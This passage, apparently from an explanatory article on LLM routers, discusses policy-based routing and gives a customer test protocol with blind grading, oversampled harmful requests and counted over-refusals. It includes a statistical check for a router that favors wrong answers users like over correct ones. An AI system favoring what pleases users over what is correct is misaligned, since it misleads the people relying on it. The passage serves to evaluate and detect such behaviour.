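Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the router's choice is arbitrary when two policies overlap. For example, a question about a confidentiality agreement fits both "review contract clauses" and "analyze legal documents". They also acknowledge that even perfect matching gives a bad answer if the policy's author assigns an unsuitable model.

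The policy's author therefore makes the value judgment that the training labels would otherwise contain. The "human preferences" in the paper's subtitle are those of whoever writes the policies, who may not be the person asking the question. An author who assigns models by their rank on a voting leaderboard reintroduces the bias of the votes. An author who wants to save money can quietly assign a cheap model to medical questions, but anyone with access to the table can see that choice, and correcting it takes one edit and no retraining.

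Written policies also treat all requests of one kind alike, so an easy contract and a difficult one go to the same model unless the policy's author separates them. This limitation may matter less than it seems to. In LLMRouterBench, the leading routers did about as well as sending every request in a dataset to the model that performed best on that dataset, which suggests that much of what they had learned was also how to tell kinds of request apart.

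### A test protocol

A customer can test a router's choices without knowing what labels it trained on. The following steps combine methods from these studies.

1. Before testing, write down the lowest acceptable accuracy, the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers and the budget. Draw a random sample of real requests, and use half to choose the router's settings and half for the final test. Under the assumptions above, 300 requests in the final half give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.
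2. Record which model the router picks for each request, and collect answers to the same requests from the main models in the pool. Experts then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and ordinary users say which they prefer. The router's vendor should never see the final half or its grades.
3. Compare the router with the best single model and with random mixing between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, counting the router's own fee. Use the first half of the sample to choose these models.
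4. Add extra harmful and high-stakes requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic, and report the results for each group separately. Count refusals of harmless requests too. If a router gives no harmful answers to 60 harmful requests, its true rate could still be almost 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure.
5. Deploy the router only if it meets every limit with a margin for sampling error.

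The two sets of grades can also be used to check directly whether a router favors wrong answers that users like. Suppose a router divides its requests equally between two models, and the test includes 36 requests on which one model is right but users prefer the other's wrong answer. Choosing at random would pick the correct model about 18 times. If the router picks it only 12 times, it probably favors what users like over what is correct, since a result that low would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

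The customer should repeat the test whenever the pool, the prices, the settings or the router changes, and include some new requests each time so that the sample reflects current use. A sudden shift in how much traffic each model receives can reveal a change that the vendor didn't announce. Customers of Microsoft's router can also restrict it to the models they have tested and add a new one only after it passes. This restriction doesn't keep a model available after Microsoft retires it, so the customer should also repeat the test after a retirement.
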